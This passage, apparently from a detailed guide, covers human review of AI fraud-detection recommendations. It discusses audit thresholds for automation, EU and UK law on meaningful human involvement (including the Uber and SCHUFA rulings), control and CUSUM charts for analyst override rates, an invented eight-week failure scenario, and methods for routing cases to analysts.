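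It therefore makes sense to use seeded cases to track changes in the catch rate, and a smaller continuous audit to estimate the AI error rate and find new kinds of mistake. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), advises organisations to document their sampling method and sample size. A written method also makes it harder for a busy manager to swap difficult cases for quick ones.

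### How long an audit stays valid

In August 2026, Deng published a framework for deciding when fraud operations have enough audit evidence to let an AI act alone. It starts from the proof, mentioned earlier, that the data on file fit both an entirely honest batch of new payments and an entirely fraudulent one. Any rule based on those data gives the same decision in both cases, so a guarantee of less than 2% fraud based on such a rule would be false for the fraudulent batch.

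More old audits do not solve this, because they would also be the same in both cases. The company has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. Deng's framework then allows automation only if:

B + r·g ≤ α

B is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate in past audits, r is the largest assumed rise per period, g is the average age of the audit labels, and α is the highest error rate the company will accept. In each period, the procedure has seven steps:

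1. Select events for audit at random, giving each the same chance.
2. Use only the audit labels that have already arrived.
3. For each possible score threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen in advance, and calculate the labels' average age.
4. Authorise the threshold only if B + r·g is within the limit.
5. Choose the authorised thresholds that automate the most approvals and blocks.
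6. If the two ranges overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to analysts, and count audits of automated events as part of the workload.

In one example, 6,643 audits of online payments found 85 errors, and the labels were 15.2 days old on average. The upper estimate of the error rate was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit. The framework allowed automatic approval on the assumption that the error rate was not rising. If the company had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the estimate would have been 2.06% and the approval threshold would have failed.

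Deng tested the framework on three public datasets. The last column of the table is for the case where the error rate can rise by 2.5% of the accepted limit in each period. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and a longer time step for the Bitcoin data. The Bitcoin data cover a broader range of illicit transactions than payment fraud.

| Dataset | Automated, no rise assumed | Review workload, no rise assumed | Automated, rise allowed |
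|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

Automation and workload add up to more than 100% because people audit some of the automated events. More audits provide more evidence for automation but use more staff time. In a separate set of runs on the online payments, the workload was 27.0% with a 5% audit rate, 23.2% with 10% and 37.6% with 30%. Average workload also hides peaks, and on the card payments every event needed human review in at least 5% of periods.

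The high automation figures depend on the assumption that the error rate has not changed. In stress tests where the error rate had risen above the limit, a company that assumed no rise authorised unsafe automation up to 99.96% of the time. With the correct allowance for the rise, the figure was at most 4.06%. An allowance 50% too large made unsafe automation very rare, but it also blocked nearly all safe automation. The framework does not include a way to determine the correct allowance.

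The limit also applies to the number of errors, not their value. Among automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments.

Deng simulated the audits and label delays by revealing a random selection of the datasets' existing labels on a schedule, so the simulated auditors never made mistakes or disagreed. The datasets contained no analyst decisions, so the experiments could not estimate h or f. When the evidence for automation is too weak, the framework sends cases back to analysts, which protects customers only if the analysts are good at catching errors.

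## When the law treats human review as real

In the EU and the UK, a person's rights after a fraud decision can depend on whether an analyst really reviewed the case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing an order for headphones would probably not be significant enough, but freezing a bank account or stopping a benefit could well be.

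The prohibition does not apply if the person has consented or the decision is necessary for a contract, as *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains. EU or national law can also authorise fully automated decisions, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. A company that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. These duties do not apply if a human made the decision, so the company has a reason to describe even a glance at the case as a review.

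### What a reviewer needs

European data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated if the human involvement is a token gesture. Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider all the relevant data. An analyst who needs a manager's permission to release a payment may lack that authority, and one who sees only an AI agent's summary may lack some of the relevant data.

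Review time also matters, although neither the GDPR nor the UK rules set a minimum. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists available time among the conditions for effective oversight. It warns that a badly designed process can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

The hardest part to establish afterwards is whether the analyst considered the case. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

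### The drivers Uber accused of fraud

A Dutch case shows what happens when a company has to prove that its human review is real. Uber permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It accused them of posing as both driver and passenger to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them (Van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*).

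Uber said its software only raised the first suspicion, using dozens of rules. A specialist team then investigated, following protocols that required it to look at other facts. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. As described, this process is stricter than review by a single analyst.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention. But as Gellert and colleagues explain, Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description. The court therefore did not need to examine how the employees worked in practice.

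On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. In the court's view, the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers' case, reports that Uber had also left the employees' qualifications and knowledge unclear (*Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber*, 2023). The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

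The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. The ruling shows the value of evidence that someone considered the particular person's situation, though it doesn't require an interview in every case.

Uber lost on the other three closures because it could not show that the employees had done more than approve them without thinking. The court did not establish that this was all they had done. A fraud team that reviews cases carefully but keeps no record of its work could lose for the same reason.

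In a separate case about drivers in France, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. The decisions included temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which Uber's system made with no human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber strongly disagrees and says its policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

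If the fine stands, a fraud team will have to consider when its review takes place. A triage system that freezes an account until an analyst is free affects the customer before anyone reviews the case. Under the regulator's reasoning, that freeze could count as an automated decision even if the later review is excellent. So could an automatic refusal issued because a case expired in the queue.

### When the score is already the decision

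In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the bank's decision, and the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

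A company that sells fraud scores to merchants could be in SCHUFA's position if the merchants nearly always follow the scores and the consequences for their customers are serious enough. This is an inference, because the court ruled only on credit scores that one company supplied to another.

The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The hypothetical team follows 90% of its AI's recommendations, but the AI is right in 90% of cases, so even a perfect analyst who never saw its advice would agree with it that often. A better test is whether the recommendation changes the decision. A manager could give all the analysts the same closed cases, showing half of them an "approve" recommendation and the other half "block", and compare their decisions. If most analysts chose whichever action they saw, the team would be relying heavily on the AI, whatever its override rate.

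Earlier steps can matter too. In 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data to identify possible welfare fraud. The court found that merely submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect on that person, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). But it decided the case under the right to private life and left open whether the reports were automated decisions under Article 22.

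### The UK test since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, but stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

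A decision is solely automated under the new law if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things like a person's behaviour or reliability. Many fraud scores involve profiling. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Someone who checks a sample of decisions a week later would not meet that standard.

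The required safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that people lose these specific rights if the human involvement was meaningful, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. The article also considers another protection against public bodies, the long-standing *Tameside* duty, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. An official who accepted an AI's fraud finding without looking for an obvious missing document might breach this duty.

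In March 2026, the UK regulator, the ICO, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, its draft guidance on the new test. The draft proposes a broad meaning for "decision", according to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The ICO's impact assessment (2026) for the draft found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so fraud teams have had to work from a draft.

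### Article 14 and the exception for financial fraud

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design of the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI and requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
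- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or specify how to measure one.

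Most payment-fraud systems fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its entry for credit scoring excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. The exclusion applies only to that entry, so a fraud system can still be high-risk if its purpose matches another.

| Use of the AI | Probable position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's ability to repay a loan | High-risk |
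| Detecting fraudulent card payments | Not high-risk |
| Deciding whether to stop or reclaim an essential public benefit because of fraud | High-risk |
| Selecting benefit claims for a fraud investigation | Depends on the system's purpose and its role in the decision |
| Deciding whether to dismiss a worker for fraud | High-risk, under the employment entry |

The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, so an agency could not rely on the exemption for a system that scores each claimant's likelihood of fraud. A ride-hailing company that used AI to decide whether to close drivers' accounts could also come under the employment entry, even if it did so to catch fraud.

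Article 14 does not apply in practice yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed its duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, including to payment-fraud systems that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that organisations preparing for these dates have little practical guidance. They worked with staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions about what evidence a provider should collect. Their example is recruitment, but one of their concerns applies equally to AI agents for fraud review. A company that builds on another firm's language model may not get the technical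 information it needs to show compliance, which makes oversight harder for the organisation using the product.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that, given the SCHUFA ruling, a decision could still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer had met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

### Records that could serve as evidence

The signals and tests in earlier sections produce much of the evidence that Uber lacked. No court or regulator has approved the following list of records, but each one relates to something a reviewer needs.

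| Requirement | Useful record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overrides that took effect without a manager's approval | Whether analysts felt free to object |
| Access to evidence | Original records the analyst opened before deciding | Whether the analyst read them |
| Competence | Training and results on seeded cases | Whether analysts would notice new kinds of error |
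| Time | Handling times, queue lengths and expired cases | How analysts used the time |
| Actual consideration | First decisions made without the AI, contact with the customer, and specific reasons | Whether the decision was right |

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the system prompted the person to review more closely, and whether and why the person agreed. The reasons for agreeing matter because most disputes will involve people the AI flagged and the analyst did not clear. A team that records reasons only when analysts override the AI would have none for these cases.

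The records also have to last long enough. The AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. In the Amsterdam appeal, the court quoted an email about one driver's account that was sent two years and eight months before the ruling.

An override rate cannot prove compliance on its own. If the invented team rejected every tenth recommendation without reading the cases, it would keep its usual override rate of 10%, but would correct only about 7 of the day's 72 wrong recommendations and overturn about 65 correct ones.

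A legal minimum override rate could make decisions worse. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases, a required override rate of 5% would force even perfect analysts to make about 22 wrong overrides a day. An organisation that almost never overrides its AI should still expect questions, which it could answer with seeded cases and blind second reviews.

### The case against requiring human oversight

Some critics think the law should rely much less on human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them, so requiring it makes a flawed system look safe, and the official who signs the decision may take the blame for a fault in the algorithm. The paper found that 12 of 19 policies restricting solely automated decisions gave people a right to human intervention afterwards.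 That right mainly helps people who know about it and object in time, and in Michigan appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud findings.

*Unequal Uncertainty* raises a related concern about systems that require careful review only when the model is uncertain. Analysts may approve confident recommendations automatically, yet their presence could still let the organisation avoid the UK safeguards. If the model is confidently wrong about one group of customers, they would have neither a proper review nor the rights that come with an automated decision.

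The main reply is that institutions can test whether oversight works and act if it does not. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by whether a reviewer is present. They assign reviewers to correct individual outputs, developers to look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers to enforce the rules. In a fraud team, if an analyst missed a cluster of errors, the developers could still catch it.

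The 2021 paper also proposes giving institutions more responsibility by requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that people can oversee it, before putting it into use. Both sides therefore agree that somebody should test human oversight. They differ mainly on how much to rely on oversight and whether an organisation may use a system before having that evidence.

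The Uber cases partly support each side. A court looked past the company's description of its process, and a regulator imposed a very large fine. But the fine came six years after the French drivers first complained in 2020. Requiring a fraud team to measure its catch rate before launch could expose a symbolic review much sooner, but neither Article 22 nor Article 14 explicitly requires that test.

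## Reading the signals together and responding

Each warning signal has several possible causes, but each cause affects the other signals differently. A manager who looks at several signals together can usually narrow the causes to one or two and then choose a test.

### Joint patterns and the tests that confirm them

| What the signals show together | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
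| More overrides, mostly in one segment | Fault in the model or its data | Recheck a sample of the segment's overrides; most should be right |
| More overrides, and audits find many of them wrong | Distrust, poor training or fatigue | Seed correct recommendations; compare early and late shifts to isolate fatigue |
| Fewer overrides, faster decisions, missed seeded errors | Approval without scrutiny | Blind second review of accepted recommendations |
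| Fewer overrides, steady results on seeded cases | The AI has improved | Random audit of the AI's recommendations |
| Stable overrides, ageing cases, normal time per case | Staffing shortage | Compare arrivals with analysts on duty, hour by hour |
| More overrides and ageing cases, but no more alerts | Analysts are correcting a worse AI, or are too suspicious of it | Recheck overrides before pressing for speed |
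| Overrides and queue back to normal after a busy spell, more missed seeded errors | Hurried approvals hiding an AI fault | Split the override rate by segment; audit accepted recommendations |

Two causes can occur at once, so the table only suggests where to look first. The tests can be small. Suppose the invented team's override rate has risen from 10% to 18%, and a senior analyst rechecks 30 overrides chosen at random. About 27 of them should be right if the AI's error rate has doubled, but only about 14 if the analysts have become too suspicious. At 15 minutes a case, the recheck takes less than a day.

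The first thing to check is the data. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of maternity care, advises this because an alarm shows only that a rate has changed, not necessarily that performance has. For example, a fraud team's log may have started counting expired cases as accepted recommendations.

### Daily control charts

A manager also has to decide whether a change is large enough to investigate. A control chart plots a measure over time between two limits that it should rarely cross by chance. Walter Shewhart introduced the method in manufacturing about a century ago, and hospitals now use it widely. The version for percentages, called a p-chart, has these limits:

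p ± 3·√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the normal rate and n is the number of cases. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate varies by chance. With 720 reviews a day and a normal rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.12 percentage points, so the limits are about 6.6% and 13.4%, or 48 and 96 overrides. If nothing has changed, about three days in 1,000 will fall outside these limits.

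The limits widen when there are fewer alerts. On a public holiday with only 100 alerts, they are 1% and 19%. *The I′-chart* gives a healthcare example where an apparent alarm disappeared once the chart allowed for the small sample.

Large samples can cause the opposite problem. The formula assumes that only chance moves the rate, but real rates also vary with the day of the week or the mix of customers. With thousands of cases a day, the limits become so narrow that this ordinary variation crosses them. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains a correction that multiplies the width of the limits by the extra variation between periods. If the invented team's rate varied 1.5 times as much as chance predicts, its limits would be about 5% and 15%.

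A segment with 36 alerts a day has an upper limit of 25%, so ten overrides in a day would set off an alarm. Its lower limit is below zero, so a daily chart can't show that analysts have stopped objecting. Over a five-day week the lower limit rises to 3.3%, and a weekly chart can show when the override rate falls below it.

### Cumulative charts for slow drift

The segment fault described earlier raises the team's total from 72 overrides a day to 86, which is inside the daily limits. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect such a change by adding up small differences over many days. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the standard formula:

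C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + W_t)

The running total C changes by W after each case. If p₀ is the normal override rate and p₁ is the lowest elevated rate worth detecting, then W is ln(p₁/p₀) for an override and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] for an accepted recommendation. If p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 12%, an override adds 0.182 and an acceptance subtracts 0.022.

For a team with 720 cases a day, a simple daily version works almost as well. The manager adds the day's overrides to the running total, subtracts 79, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. 79 is halfway between the normal 72 overrides a day and the 86 the manager wants to detect. An alarm at any total above 24 would sound by mistake less than once in two working years, on average. It would detect a rise to 86 in about four working days, while the daily chart would take about nine. A second total, which grows on days with fewer than 65 overrides,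 would detect a slow fall.

This agrees with the international standards body ISO (2011), which says CUSUM charts can detect a change large enough to matter up to three times as fast as Shewhart charts.

Hubig and colleagues recommend setting the alarm level by simulating many periods in which nothing has changed, recording the highest total in each, and choosing a level that only, say, 1% of those periods exceed. In their simulations, the charts missed most real declines in hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year. A chart of one analyst's results on seeded cases would have the same weakness, because each analyst sees only about one planted error a day.

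A running total of actual minus expected overrides is easier to understand, but good results in one period can hide bad results in the next, as Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) warn in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. If the total has dropped to −100 during a quiet month, 100 extra overrides only bring it back to zero. A CUSUM avoids this because it never goes below zero. Their chart, designed for surgeons, plots the simple total and colours the periods in which a CUSUM has detected a change.

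### Changing cases and too many charts

Suppose 72 of the invented team's daily alerts concern new accounts, where analysts normally override 28% of recommendations, and the other 648 concern established customers, where they override 8%. The team would then expect 72 overrides a day. If a sales promotion doubles the alerts about new accounts while the daily total stays at 720, the expected number of overrides rises to 86, the same number the segment fault produces, even though nothing is wrong.

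A chart can adjust for this by giving each case its own expected chance of an override and adding these up. The alarm levels may also need recalculating. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, ran more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery and found that changes in the patient mix considerably altered the charts' false alarm rate.

A team should adjust the expected number of overrides only for things that an AI fault cannot change, such as the age of the account. If it adjusted for the AI's recommendation, a fault that doubled the recommended blocks would also raise the expected number, and the chart would partly hide the fault.

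Watching many charts creates false alarms, just as watching many segments does. A manager who tracks four measures for each of ten analysts has 40 charts and should expect a false alarm about every two weeks. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) describes a method for limiting the share of alarms that are false across many CUSUM charts. A small team could instead require action on alarms from only three or four charts and use the others only to investigate.

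Zamir suggests a sensible routine of looking at alarms the same day, reviewing trends weekly, and manually checking a random batch of decisions by unsupervised agents each month. He warns that the first couple of weeks will probably be noisy while the team adjusts the alarm levels.

### An invented failure over eight weeks

Suppose an address supplier changes its data format for one country in week 2 and for other countries later. The AI starts to treat the affected customers' postcodes as missing, and 60% of its recommendations for those customers are wrong. Its recommendations are still wrong in 10% of other cases, and analysts still override 2% of correct recommendations. The team receives 720 alerts a day throughout.

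| Week | Affected alerts a day | AI error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Backlog at end of week | Wrong final decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 82% | 10% | 0 | 26 |
| 2 | 36 | 12.5% | 82% | 12% | 0 | 29 |
| 3 | 72 | 15% | 82% | 14% | 0 | 32 |
| 4 | 144 | 20% | 82% | 18% | 70 | 37 |
| 5 | 144 | 20% | 70% | 16% | 12 | 55 |
| 6 | 144 | 20% | 56% | 13% | 0 | 75 |
| 7 | 144 | 20% | 42% | 10% | 0 | 95 |
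| 8 | 144 | 20% | 42% | 10% | 0 | 95 |

The analysts do their job well for the first four weeks, catching 82% of the errors, so the override rate rises with the AI's error rate. A chart of the affected segment would almost certainly give an alarm on the first day of the fault, and a CUSUM for the whole team probably would by the end of week 2. But this team has only a daily chart of its total, which gives an alarm in week 3. The manager assumes the analysts are being overcautious and doesn't recheck any overrides.

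An override takes 15 minutes and an acceptance takes 5, so by week 4 the team has 2% more work than it can do, and 70 cases are waiting by Friday. The manager asks everyone to return to the team's usual average of six minutes a case, and analysts start to accept recommendations they would previously have questioned.

By week 7 the override rate, average handling time and queue are back to normal, but the team makes more than three and a half times as many wrong decisions as in week 1. Over the eight weeks, it makes about 1,180 more wrong decisions than it would have without the fault. Roughly nine in ten of those come in weeks 5 to 8, when the override rate and the backlog are improving or already normal.

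Gandy and Lau's chart keeps running after an alarm so that it can show when a process has returned to normal. If the manager applied it to this team's override rate, it could show a recovery while the errors were at their worst. A return to the normal rate is good evidence of recovery only if the manager knows what caused it.

Two checks would reveal the problem in week 7. The first is to compare override rates by segment. If the catch rate has fallen equally everywhere, analysts override 26% of recommendations in the affected segment and 6% elsewhere, which happen to average 10%. The second is to plant ten errors a day for a working week. Analysts would catch about 21 of the 50, instead of the usual 41.

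### Responses and the authority to order them

| Response | When it fits | Who could order it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a segment, so that analysts decide its cases without the AI's recommendation | Most of the segment's overrides prove right | Shift manager, immediately | Each case takes longer |
| Withdraw automatic approval or blocking | Recent audits no longer support it | Head of fraud risk | Many more cases to review |
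| Restore an earlier model | Errors began with a model update | Model owner and head of fraud risk | The old model may miss newer kinds of fraud |
| Hide the recommendation until the analyst decides | Analysts miss seeded errors | Review manager | Slower decisions |
| Add staff | There is too much work, and the overrides are sound | Head of operations | New reviewers may make more mistakes |
| Reopen past cases | An audit finds errors that still affect customers | Heads of fraud risk and compliance | Uses many hours of review time |

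This division of authority is only a suggestion, but it follows a principle in Deng's framework, where the people who own the risk set the acceptable error rates and operations staff supply the audit rates and workload limits. A manager whose bonus depends on a short queue should not decide how many errors are acceptable.

Stopping the AI should also require less permission than restarting it. If a shift manager holds a healthy segment by mistake, the team loses some time, but waiting for a committee to approve a hold may let hundreds of errors through. Before ending a hold, someone could do a blind review of 30 new recommendations from the segment. In the invented failure, about 3 would be wrong if the fault were fixed and about 18 if it were not.

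Acting early also makes a response easier to staff. If a case takes 15 minutes without a recommendation, holding the 36 affected alerts in week 2 would raise the team's utilisation to about 97%, which is tight but possible. Holding 144 in week 4 would raise it to 117%, and the team would need 13 analysts instead of ten to bring it back to 90%.

Withdrawing automatic action gives analysts more cases to review, and how many more depends on which action is withdrawn. At the online merchant described earlier, sending every automatic rejection to analysts would have added about a fifth to the cases in the review band. Sending them every automatic approval would have multiplied those cases more than sixfold, so the merchant could have withdrawn automatic approval for only part of its traffic. Deng's tests suggest that a single warning level, such as 80% of the acceptable error rate, doesn't suit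 every range of scores, because some ranges have much more audit evidence than others.

In the hypothetical failure, restoring an earlier model would not have helped, because both versions would have read the same faulty addresses. Adding staff would have cleared the backlog without fixing the AI, but it would have been better than asking analysts to hurry.

Reopening cases takes the most work, so the team has to choose where to start. From week 2 to week 8, analysts accepted about 2,580 recommendations in the affected segment, about 37% of them wrong. Elsewhere, about 5% of the recommendations they accepted in weeks 5 to 8 were wrong. At 15 minutes each, reopening the segment's cases would take about 645 hours, or eight full working days for the whole team. Accounts that are still frozen are a sensible place to start, because correcting a mistake there helps the customer immediately.

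### Matching cases to analysts

A team can also try to prevent errors by sending each case to whoever is most likely to decide it correctly. Methods known as learning to defer use past decisions to predict who that will be, then assign the case to the AI or to a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that the original methods ignored how many cases a person could handle. If one analyst were better than everyone else at everything, those methods would send that analyst every case.

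When reviewers have limited capacity, it is better to assign cases in a batch than one at a time. Suppose a senior analyst has a 5% chance of error on an easy case and 10% on a hard one, a junior analyst has 10% and 40%, and each has time for one case. A system that assigns the easy case first will give it to the senior analyst and leave the hard one to the junior, which produces 0.45 errors on average. Swapping the cases reduces that to 0.20.

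*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for testing such methods, with synthetic bank account applications and the simulated decisions of 50 fraud analysts. The analysts differ in skill, bias and dependence on the AI's score, and each can take only a limited number of cases. The paper compares assigning cases at random with assigning them by predicted error in 300 scenarios.

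The table gives error scores for five of those scenarios, all with the same capacity, and a lower score is better. Each missed fraud adds 1 to the score, as do about 19 wrong rejections together. The AI alone scored 918.

| Simulated analysts | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all types | 750 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 777 |
| Strongly influenced by the AI's score | 814 | 784 |
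| Rely on only a few facts | 764 | 737 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712 | 682 |

Prediction helped when the analysts had simple habits, but random assignment worked better for the standard analysts and the mixture. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' mistakes well. A real team could easily have the same problem, because it would also have no labels for most of the payments it blocked.

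A later method called DeCCaF did better. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, used one model to predict the errors of the whole team, so it could learn from habits that analysts share. If x_ij is 1 when case i goes to decision-maker j and 0 otherwise, the system chooses the assignments that minimise the total expected cost:

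Σ_i Σ_j (predicted cost of error)_ij · x_ij

Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and nobody may exceed their capacity.

The researchers tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts and an AI classifier, each handling about a tenth of the alerts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than random assignment in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive.

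DeCCaF needed only one analyst's decision per past case, which is what a normal team has. It learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, which the invented team would make in 40 working days. But those cases had been assigned to analysts at random, and the researchers knew the right answer to every one. The FiFAR paper says that simulated analysts cannot replace real ones, and that a team would need its own analysts' decisions to train such a system. A fraud team therefore has reason to test routing on a small scale, alongside random assignment, before relying on it.

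More recent work deals with conditions that change during the day. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns how good each decision-maker is while the work is going on. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes a penalty for waiting, so sending a case to a person becomes less worthwhile as the queue grows. Zeimarani and colleagues mention another method, FALCON, which accounts for analyst fatigue. They note that FALCON, FiFAR and DeCCaF all leave out decision deadlines and irreversible actions, both of which matter for instant payments.

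Routing also makes the monitoring signals harder to interpret. Suppose one analyst catches 90% of the AI's easy errors and 60% of its hard ones, while a colleague catches 80% and 40%. If 80% of the AI errors routed to the first analyst are hard, compared with 20% of those routed to the colleague, the first analyst will catch 66% overall and the colleague 72%, so the better analyst will look worse. Alves and colleagues propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

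### When a measure becomes a target

The manager asked analysts to average six minutes a case. Because overrides take longer, analysts can meet that average only if they override no more than 10% of recommendations, but the AI was wrong in 20% of cases at the time. The request sounded harmless because six minutes was the team's normal average. A target of five minutes would have allowed no overrides.

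A manager who sets a minimum override rate causes the same problem as the legal minimum discussed earlier. If the manager required a 12% rate in week 1, analysts would have to override 14 more recommendations a day. If they chose these at random, wrong decisions would rise from 26 a day to about 40.

A target for seeded cases is less harmful, but it gives analysts a reason to learn what the planted cases look like. Managers whose performance reviews depend on having few alarms similarly have an incentive to widen the chart limits or blame a broken segment on a change in the case mix.

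If a team needs a speed target, it should set separate times for accepted and overridden cases, so that analysts don't have to accept a doubtful recommendation to improve their average. Someone outside the review team should set the alarm limits and keep a record of every change to them.
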